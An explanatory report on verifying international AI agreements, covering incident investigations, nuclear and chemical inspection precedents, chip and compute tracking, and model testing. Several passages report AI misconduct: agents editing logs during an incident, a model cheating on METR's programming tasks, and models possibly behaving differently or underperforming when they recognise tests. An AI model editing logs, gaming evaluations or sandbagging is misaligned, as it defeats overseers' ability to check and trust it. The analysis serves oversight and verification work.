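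Some agents edited the logs they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those separately. Developers should record agents' actions where the agents cannot change them. After an incident, they could also send a UN office a cryptographic hash of each log, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. If anyone later altered the log, its hash would no longer match. The company could keep the logs, and the hash would work like the seal on a sample from Ghouta. The hash would not reveal changes made before it was sent, so it has to arrive within hours.

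Investigators need **access to the model** to answer any question about what it might do next. Logs show what the agents did under one set of conditions. Investigators would want to repeat the test with one condition changed, for example with solvable tasks or without contact between agents, to see whether the behaviour disappears. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model and told METR that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented these experiments.

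The Syria team could divide a sample and send it to several laboratories, but sending a copy of a dangerous model to each one would increase the risk of theft. It would be safer for the company to preserve the model and let two or more teams take turns running it in an isolated facility. Each team should choose its own tests, and no team should see another's results until all have finished.

A **standing roster** would remove the developer's power to choose its investigators. METR wrote that it depends on good relations with companies and worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders. It said these concerns influenced its judgement calls during drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions. A UN team would have less reason to worry about being invited back. But governments would nominate the roster's members, as they do for the Mechanism, and some might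 nominate people loyal to a domestic company their government favours. The Secretary-General should therefore choose each team from the roster and exclude anyone with a stake in the company under investigation or one of its competitors.

The roster would also need computing power and analysis tools from a supplier not involved in the incident. Suppose the 1,300 transcripts average about 1.5 million words (two million tokens) each. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read them all. The Hugging Face researchers had little choice but to use AI to read them. They could not rule out that the model had misled them about the conduct of other agents, including copies of itself. Using two unrelated models and having people check a random sample would reduce that risk.

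**Secure handling** has to protect trade secrets and methods of attack without letting the company edit the findings. OpenAI controlled the redactions in METR's report, and METR could only negotiate the wording. Under a UN procedure, the company could propose redactions, but the head of the investigation would decide on them and keep the full version in a restricted annex. The statement at the top of METR's report is worth copying, because readers need to know whether redactions affected the conclusions. If a company refused to hand over anything on these terms, the investigators could work under its supervision on its premises, as METR and Redwood did, provided that the company could not veto what they wrote.

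The team would also need a **rule on attribution** before it begins. OpenAI identified its own agents, but a company that stayed silent might be hard to identify, particularly if its agents worked through other people's servers. If a model's weights are public, the developer may have had nothing to do with the attack. The Assembly should let investigators name the model and whoever was running it, and state how confident they are in each identification. Investigators should also establish who knew about warning signs and when, which the agreement with OpenAI left out. Courts should still decide whether the company broke the law or owes compensation. No state could veto an Assembly mandate of this kind, but the host state could still refuse access once it expected investigators to name its own company.

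## What treaties add to inspection

A treaty can limit such refusals because states that ratify it agree to inspections before anyone has accused them of anything. Most proposals for inspecting AI take the IAEA as their model.

### How the IAEA got its powers

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in a speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He wanted the nuclear powers to give it some of their uranium and plutonium for peaceful uses, which would also leave them with less for bombs. Eight states began drafting the agency's founding treaty, the Statute. The United States negotiated separately with the Soviet Union, which joined an enlarged drafting group in late 1955.

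The UN General Assembly had a small formal role. In resolution 810 (IX) of December 1954, it noted that negotiations were under way and hoped for an agency "without delay". According to its *International co-operation in developing the peaceful uses of atomic energy* (1954), the Soviet Union wanted the agency to be responsible to the Assembly and, in some cases, to the Security Council. The Assembly's political committee rejected this by 43 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions. The Soviet bloc supported the resolution anyway, and the United States offered the future agency 100 kg of reactor fuel, as Physics Today's *Atoms for Peace Proposal* (1955) reported.

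In autumn 1956, 82 states met to settle the text of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Statute, and 70 of them signed it on 26 October. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) credits countries without nuclear technology for many of the late changes. These countries strengthened the General Conference, where every member has a vote, though the smaller Board of Governors kept most of the power. The Statute reserves seats on the Board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

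Joining the IAEA does not oblige a state to accept inspections. Under the Statute, safeguards cover projects that the agency assists and any other activities for which a state requests them. A general duty to accept inspections came later, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. In Article III, quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, each party without nuclear weapons undertakes to accept safeguards and to negotiate an agreement on them with the IAEA. Inspectors' right to enter a Japanese reactor therefore comes from three documents, not from Resolution 810 (IX). The Statute empowers the IAEA to inspect, the NPT obliges Japan to accept inspection, and an agreement between Japan and the IAEA settles the details.

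The NPT does not impose this duty on the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. They have voluntarily given the IAEA lists of facilities it may choose to inspect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an account of the NPT as a bargain in which the other states gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. An AI treaty that exempted the leading powers in the same way would leave out the United States and China.

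### From a declaration to the Security Council

Safeguards start with what a state declares. It keeps national accounts of its nuclear material, reports them to the IAEA and supplies the design of each plant. The IAEA then checks the accounts of each plant, or part of a plant, with a simple equation:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 40 kg. It takes in 800 kg, ships out 790 kg, and measures 45 kg at the end of the year:

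40 + 800 − 790 − 45 = 5 kg.

The IAEA judges how serious a loss of nuclear material would be using "significant quantities", the approximate amounts from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. These exceed what the finished bomb would contain because they allow for waste in processing. The IAEA also estimates how long it would take to turn each material into bomb components, which helps determine how often inspectors need to visit.

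| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The 5 kg unaccounted for in the example is below the threshold for plutonium, and may not be missing at all, because plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error. For this type of plant the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 percent, which on 800 kg is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. If inspectors raised the alarm only when more than 13 kg was unaccounted for, they would limit false alarms to about 5 percent but miss a theft of 8 kg roughly three times out of four.

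Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. An electronic seal can record every opening of a container through a loop of optical fibre in the lid, while cameras record the storage hall between visits. These devices make it harder for a state to replace real fuel with dummies, or to borrow material from another plant until the inspectors have left. If a seal is broken, inspectors measure the contents again, because a broken seal does not prove theft. The accounts are more reliable at plants where the material comes in separate items, such as fuel assemblies, because inspectors can count them and the equation should give exactly zero.

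The IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), also protects the host's interests. A state can object to an individual inspector and ask for another, although repeated refusals go to the Board. Inspectors must protect trade secrets, and they examine especially sensitive designs on the state's premises instead of taking copies away.

If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the IAEA's Director General, who passes the report to the Board. Under the Statute, the Board then calls on the state to correct the problem and informs all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It may also cut off assistance.

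Under the model agreement, the Board can report a state to the Security Council if the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It does not have to prove that the state diverted material to a bomb. A state can therefore bring about a finding against itself by keeping inspectors out. This is perhaps the most useful thing a treaty adds, since a state would break no legal duty by turning away inspectors from an office founded by the General Assembly. But the Board consists of governments, which can disagree about what they have found. VCDNP (2022) notes that differences in wording between the safeguards texts have led to debate about the meaning of "non-compliance".

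The Security Council then decides on any sanctions, and a permanent member can protect an ally there. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the Board's resolution of June 2025, which found Iran in breach, came years after the violations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the resolution, without waiting for the Council.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

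Iraq was a party to the NPT, and throughout the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material and found no diversion. After the Gulf War, a Security Council resolution gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors had been visiting for years, in buildings that their routine inspections did not cover.

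Inspectors could not have discovered this from the accounting equation, because it balances for a state that declares one stock of uranium honestly and hides another. The IAEA already had the right to request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but it first had to know where to look. When it requested access to two such sites in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision but left in 2003. The treaty allows any party to withdraw with three months' notice.

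The IAEA responded to Iraq with a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the measures fitted its existing powers. The rest required new consent from states and became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that adopt it sign a further agreement with the IAEA and must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site and want to see another building.

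IAEA inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a clean cotton cloth and have a laboratory search it for particles of uranium or plutonium. This may reveal work that ended long before the visit. If the IAEA finds no sign of hidden material or activities, it can conclude, without claiming absolute certainty, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It first drew this conclusion for a state in 1999.

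More than 140 states have such a protocol in force, but adopting one is voluntary. Iran signed one in 2003 and has never ratified it. An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness that Iraq exploited. A company could accurately report a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and carry out a larger one at an undeclared site.

### Chemical plants and trade secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is in some ways a better precedent for AI. Its rules are the same for all 193 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and most of the plants that its inspectors visit in peacetime belong to private companies. Many of these companies make or use dual-use chemicals such as thiodiglycol, which is an ingredient of some inks and can also be turned into mustard gas. A plant that handles more than a tonne of thiodiglycol in a year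 must declare this, and a plant that handles more than 10 tonnes is subject to inspection.

The OPCW's inspectors compare production records with the declaration, look at the equipment and may take samples. Companies worry that inspectors could learn valuable recipes, so for the most intrusive inspections the convention provides for "managed access", which lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host can also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random, or restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. But if these measures prevent inspectors from seeing what they need, the host must try to answer their questions in some other way.

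Restricted analysis might transfer well to AI. An inspector's software could report whether a training run exceeded the declared compute without displaying the company's code. Logging off the computers would be much less suitable, because a data centre's computers hold most of what inspectors come to see.

The convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request that it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and give them some access inside within 108 hours.

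No state has publicly requested a challenge inspection since 1997. An accusing government may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host used those 108 hours to clean up, the suspect can claim to have been cleared. The accuser may also expect a challenge in return. Supporters argue that the threat of inspection still deters cheating, which is plausible but hard to test.

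National law can also weaken the obligation to accept inspections. In 1998 the US Congress authorised the president to refuse any inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. A government that regards frontier AI as a strategic asset could well do the same after ratifying an AI treaty.

### A sensor network for a treaty that is not in force

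The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. A preparatory commission in Vienna nevertheless runs most of the treaty's monitoring system. More than 300 of the planned 337 stations and laboratories are ready. The stations use seismometers, underwater microphones, detectors of very low-frequency sound, and filters that catch radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

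The states that signed the treaty created the commission, although the General Assembly had helped to rescue the treaty itself. India had blocked the text at the negotiating conference in Geneva, where every decision needed consensus, so Australia took it to the Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. On 19 November the signatories met in New York and founded the commission through a resolution of their own, which gave it the legal capacity to employ staff, sign contracts and make agreements with the countries that host its stations. Its members are the states that have signed the treaty, whether or not they have ratified it, and they share its costs.

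The IAEA also started work early, but on a different legal basis. An annex to its Statute created a preparatory commission on the first day of signature, months before the Statute took effect. The Statute also allowed the commission to borrow money from the UN. States that sign an AI treaty could use either method to start hiring inspectors and testing equipment while parliaments debated ratification.

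The test-ban commission cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. Its sensors can detect an explosion thousands of kilometres away, but nobody can require a state to let inspectors examine the site. A similar AI body would have less to detect from a distance. Satellites may show a large data centre's buildings and cooling equipment, but they cannot show whether it is training a frontier model or serving customers.

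### How far the nuclear comparison holds for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, comes largely from private companies and changes quickly. Hatz replies that even where the comparison fails, it is useful to know in advance that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This argument is a good reason to study the IAEA, but not to copy it.

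The case for copying the IAEA is strongest for hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that, if trends continue, the largest training runs in 2030 will be 10,000 times as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They would need tens of millions of today's advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Such a project would be hard to hide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore proposes counterparts to the IAEA's methods, including audits of data centres and checks on who rents computing power.

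Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them one by one. If a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and removes 5,000, it should have exactly 115,000 at the end. But the count will still balance if a chip spends the whole year on forbidden work, because the chip never has to leave its rack. Somebody who wants to make a bomb, by contrast, has to take plutonium out of the plant, which leaves a gap in the accounts.

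This is more like the misuse of a declared reactor, whose operator can secretly insert extra uranium to produce plutonium. The IAEA can look for signs of this by measuring the reactor's heat output. AI inspectors would need a comparable way to find out what the chips had been used for, and some of the proposed methods are much more mature than others.

The number of chips also does not show what a model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* treats this as the central weakness of the comparison with nuclear inspection. An inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the machines, whereas tests can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. This is a strong argument against an agency that certifies models as safe, but a much weaker one against an agency that checks the size of training runs and whether developers ran the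 tests they promised. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that an agency confirm both the training compute and the completion of safety tests, among other things, which it could do without guaranteeing that the tests had found every danger.

Inspection is easier when there are few sites, and few data centres can currently host the largest training runs. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares AI developers to bank customers who split a large payment to avoid a reporting threshold. If the company with the run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP divided it equally among four cloud providers, each would see only 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, below a threshold of 10^26. An agency that received data from all four could add up the figures, but it would still miss computers that the company owned itself unless the treaty covered those too.

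The speed of change is a more serious problem. The IAEA has kept its 8 kg threshold for plutonium for decades because the physics stays the same. If AI algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then in three years a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Updating a threshold written into a treaty would be slow. An amendment to the IAEA's Statute, for example, needs acceptance by two-thirds of all members. But the Statute lets the Board add materials to the list it covers without an amendment. An AI treaty could similarly let a governing board revise the compute threshold every year.

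*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* presents the IAEA's slow growth as encouraging. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and they became more intrusive as states gained confidence in them. An AI agency could also begin with a few willing countries. But the IAEA got the Additional Protocol only after 40 years and the exposure of Iraq's nuclear programme. An agency overseeing frontier AI is unlikely to have that much time to learn from its mistakes.

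Private ownership is less of an obstacle than critics suggest. Companies build nearly all frontier models, whereas governments ran most of the early nuclear programmes. But the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each state to pass laws that apply to companies, and the OPCW has inspected thousands of industrial sites under this arrangement. An AI treaty would need similar laws in only a few countries at first, though those countries would have to include the United States and China.

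Unlike nuclear material, an AI model can be copied. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a plant with 8 kg less, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no inventory will show a loss. The copy may fit on a few hard drives and can run on far fewer chips than training required. Seals, cameras and accounts would therefore be most useful before and during training. They could do little about a stolen model and could not recall one that its developer had already published.

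## What can be measured and checked about AI systems

An AI inspectorate could try to check chips, the data centres that house them, the training runs that use them, the resulting models, and the developers' safety practices. For each, it would compare a declaration with independent evidence. That evidence is strongest for chips and weakest for models and safety practices, which matter most to the public.

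The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has written a brief on verifying frontier AI. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the board's definition of verification covers how developers train AI systems, what the systems can do, and whether safety testing was adequate.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions: whether the declared work happened as declared, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared data centres also did undeclared work, and whether there are undeclared data centres. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering, so good answers to three are worth little without the fourth. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that nobody could verify compliance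 with rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible.

### The footprint of a run of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a company plans a training run of 10^26 FLOP on chips like those in the earlier example, which run at 40 percent of 10^15 operations per second. In a day, one chip performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

The whole run therefore takes

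10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

To finish in 100 days, the company needs about 29,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site uses roughly 40 megawatts (MW), about as much as 30,000 American homes.

Outsiders could see much of this. Satellite images would show the construction work, the building and its cooling equipment, and infrared images would show the heat. The electricity company would notice a large load that hardly changes between day and night. An analyst could only roughly estimate the number of chips from the power figure, because 40 MW would also supply 40,000 chips drawing one kilowatt each.

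An observer still could not see what the chips were doing or confirm the 40 percent figure. At 20 percent, the same chips in the same building would perform only 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the 100 days, half the total. Power use would differ somewhat, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no false-alarm rate has been published for detecting AI training from power readings.

### Chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so new chips are easier to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. An agency could track each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Owners would declare how many chips they have, of which type, with which serial numbers and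 at which sites, and the agency could confirm much of this from producers' sales records.

Customs records would help track chips that cross borders. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points to the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks arms exports before and after shipment to confirm that the buyer is genuine and uses the goods as agreed.

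The main gap is the chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Further research would probably still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough for more than 30 runs like the one above at once, although the missing chips are presumably scattered among many owners.

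Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is. Epoch has identified buildings that house just 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

A trusted server could help to verify a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so an answer that arrives within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 km away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this method as needing engineering work but no fundamental research, and cites an estimate of less than $1 million to set it up and run it for several years. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, because otherwise a different chip could answer. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

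### Data centres

A state would declare each large data centre's location, power capacity and number of chips. Wasil and colleagues divide verification methods into three groups: those a government can use alone, such as satellite images, energy data and financial records; inspections, which need the host's consent; and methods that need special features in the chips. A UN office without a right of entry would have to start with the first group.

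Its success would depend on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten express each facility's computing power as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. They count about one kilowatt per chip, less than the 1.4 used above.

| Size of facility | Power | What a satellite could show | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or big chillers, unusual for such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
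| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The 10 MW line comes mainly from one test of a program that searches satellite images for data centres. The program found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is thin evidence, and intelligence agencies may do better. The 100-day run uses 40 MW, well above the line, but a developer could do the same run on 7,000 chips in just under 14 months, using slightly less than 10 MW.

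These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even deliberately concealed facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips "cannot be ruled out", a range that includes the 29,000 in the example. Some researchers have suggested that a state could put data centres under water, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether anyone could build them on the scale that frontier training requires. Unusual construction also increases the cheater's risk of exposure, because it involves more specialists and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to evidence from people.

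Once inspectors are inside, the work is much simpler. They can count the machines, compare serial numbers and leave cameras behind. They could also visit during construction, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants, to check that the building has no hidden rooms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes physical inspection as usable today. But inspection takes a lot of labour, and counting the machines doesn't show what their chips have computed.

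### Training runs

For a training run, a developer would declare the compute, dates, data and code, and keep the resulting model available for checks. If the developer rents its chips, the easiest evidence to check is the cloud provider's bill, where a run of 2.9 million chip-days would appear as about 70 million chip-hours. There is no such bill if the developer owns its data centre, and if it uses several providers, the chip-hours will be split across several bills.

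Software can also infer from power use and network traffic whether a cluster of chips is training a model. In one set of experiments it was right 95 percent of the time across ten types of model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false if training jobs were rare. If 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs were AI training and the software misclassified about 5 percent of each kind, it would find nine or ten of the training runs and raise about 50 false alarms. The operators in the experiments also cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work.

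*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a more exact check, and much of the later research builds on it. (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model.) Occasionally, at times the developer cannot predict, built-in software on each chip would save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory and compute a hash of it. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, consisting of the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

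An inspector would later pick a chip, read the hash and ask for the matching transcript. The inspector would then repeat parts of the training to help confirm that the transcript leads to the saved copy. Shavit thinks it plausible that a developer could not invent a second, innocent transcript that produced the same millions of numbers. Nobody has proved this, and identical training runs can give slightly different results on real hardware, so the test would need some tolerance, which a cheater might exploit.

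Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors check n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one of them is

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

With 1 percent of the chips misused, 299 checks give

1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 0.95.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of misused chips and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, so 299 checks are enough for 100,000 chips or for a million. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger fleet. The 29,000 chips in the example are 2.9 percent of a million, so inspectors would need 103 checks to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the misuse. Among ten million chips, they would need 1,034.

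The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from a complete list, that the operator cannot clean or replace a chip after learning it was picked, and that checking a misused chip always reveals the misuse. If a check worked only half the time, inspectors would need 598 checks instead of 299. If the run took place on chips missing from the list, they would not find it however many listed chips they checked. The formula also does not account for false alarms, which could cause a diplomatic crisis if inspectors accused an innocent state.

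Shavit used a fuller version that allows for chips that happened to save nothing during the run. He estimated that inspectors who checked 232,000 chips a year would have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. He assumed a world stock of ten million chips. Epoch's current count is about twice that, so roughly twice as many inspectors would be needed if the chips were as fast as he expected.

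That is still a small bureaucracy, but the estimate covers only chips with the logging software. Shavit conceded that owners could not add the software to many existing chips. He also had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so he would have exempted some chips.

### Inside the chip or beside it

Later researchers have looked for evidence that does not depend on a chip's own record of its work. Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches, which use security features inside the chip, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. They count each as a separate layer of verification, because a state that defeated one would still face the others. Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence make up the other three layers, which rely on people.

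Features inside the chip could give the most precise evidence. One such feature, confidential computing, lets a chip process data that the chip's owner cannot read, and lets it certify which program it ran. The H100 already has a version of it, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that current versions do not work across many AI chips at once, and a frontier run uses thousands. A tamper-resistant meter that counted operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then about four more years would pass before enough data centres had the new chips. The study rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed.

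Devices outside the chip could work with existing hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence at the link between a data centre and the outside world, where inspectors would have far fewer connections to watch than between individual chips. The paper does not cover undeclared computing power.

Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce and install some external devices within several months. This looks optimistic, because Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems in using such measurements to work out what a cluster has computed. They also estimate that precise results might require a device for every chip, or millions of devices. Harack and colleagues themselves want more research on the cost and difficulty of using network devices on a large scale.

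Both groups also have to deal with secrecy, since a full record of a training run contains nearly everything a competitor would want to steal. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. The developer would supply its records, the inspectors would supply their tests, and only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would come out. Hashes made during the run would show whether the developer had substituted other records. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. However, both sides would have to trust the building, the chips and the software. His earlier study still lists a plan for such a centre among the research tasks.

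States might not have to wait for this technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that greater physical access can often replace it. Inspectors who are allowed to stay in a data centre need fewer sophisticated sensors. This is politically difficult, because the methods available soonest also require governments to grant the most access.

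### How algorithmic progress erodes a threshold

Even a perfect measurement of compute would become less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency triples every year, as in the earlier example, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take one ninth (1/3²) as much two years later, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The rate is uncertain. Bengio and his co-authors cite an estimate of 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models by their scores on many tests, gives a central estimate of 6, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. For the models with the most efficient algorithms, its central estimate is 9, with a range from 3 to 40. The table applies four of these rates to the 100-day run.

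| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 7,200 | 10 MW |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| 9 times | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 360 | 0.5 MW |

If the compute needed for a training run falls threefold each year, a run that satellites could easily spot today would drop below the 10 MW threshold within two years. Faster chips would shrink the site further. Of the four problems Baker and colleagues describe, finding hidden data centres therefore gets harder fastest. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion, and they expect chip tracking to hold up better because an agency can follow a chip whether it ends up in a cluster of 100 or 100,000.

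A single yearly rate may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses an earlier estimate that efficiency grew 22,000-fold in ten years, or 2.7 times a year. The study finds that the gain might have been only 20-fold at very small scales, or about 1.35 times a year. Most of the improvement it measured came from one change, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Efficiency may therefore jump after a major advance and then improve slowly. An agency that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage every year could be far too strict in one year and too lax in the next. It would be better to check which capabilities developers are getting from smaller runs.

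The drawback of lowering the threshold is that it brings in more developers and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposed international agreements that would forbid training above a limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP, the 100-day run would need only about 290 chips and 0.4 MW, too little for satellites to detect.

Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run, for example by training it on a stronger model's answers or by giving it more computing time for each question. A rule that counts only the computing used in the original training might not capture either improvement.

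Compute is still a useful measure. The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to Bengio et al., so the newest frontier models should remain conspicuous even as older capabilities spread. Baker et al. accept that no agreement could hold back a given capability forever, but they see verification at the frontier as a way to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread widely.

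### Models

A developer would declare what its model can do, which dangerous tasks it fails at or refuses, and how it behaved in tests. Someone else could run the tests to confirm these claims. But unlike a count of chips, a test score has no single right answer, because it depends on the tasks, the tools the model may use and the marking rules.

METR's attempt to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a test result can depend on how the answers are marked. METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks and compares its results with the time that people need for the same work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the headline figure is the model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

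GPT-5.6 Sol often broke the rules or exploited loopholes in the tasks, and METR (2026) detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised the figure above 270 hours. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

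Counting a cheating attempt as a failure seems fair, because the model has not done the task. But the model might have been able to do it honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Discarding the attempts avoids that judgement but loses data from several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. If a treaty required special approval for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need approval under two of the marking rules but not under the one that counts cheating as failure, even though the model and its answers would be identical.

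A model might recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It might then follow its safety rules more carefully than it does with ordinary users, or perform worse than it could on a dangerous task. Counts of chips do not have this problem. Testers can make their tasks more realistic, read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and compare its behaviour in tests with records of normal use. These measures help, but they cannot rule out evaluation awareness.

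Inspectors would also need to know that they were testing the right model. A company could submit a well-behaved version and use another one internally. A hash of the weights, made when training ends, would show whether the tested model was the declared one. Checking whether customers or employees use that same model would require access to the computers that run the model they use.

For now, the most defensible findings about models are modest ones, such as that a named model completed a dangerous task under stated conditions.

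### Safety practices

A developer might declare that it tests every model before release, limits which employees can copy the weights, monitors its agents around the clock and stops them after a serious alert. Some of these practices leave technical evidence. For example, inspectors could check access logs to see who opened the files containing a model's weights. If the developer also promises to filter requests about biological weapons, inspectors could run the filter on a sample of requests and count how many get through.

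Other practices depend on what people do under pressure. An inspector with a checklist would have found OpenAI's monitoring in working order before the Hugging Face attack, but the on-call staff let the test continue after an alert. Inspectors would have to read internal messages and talk to staff to learn whether anybody acts on alerts.

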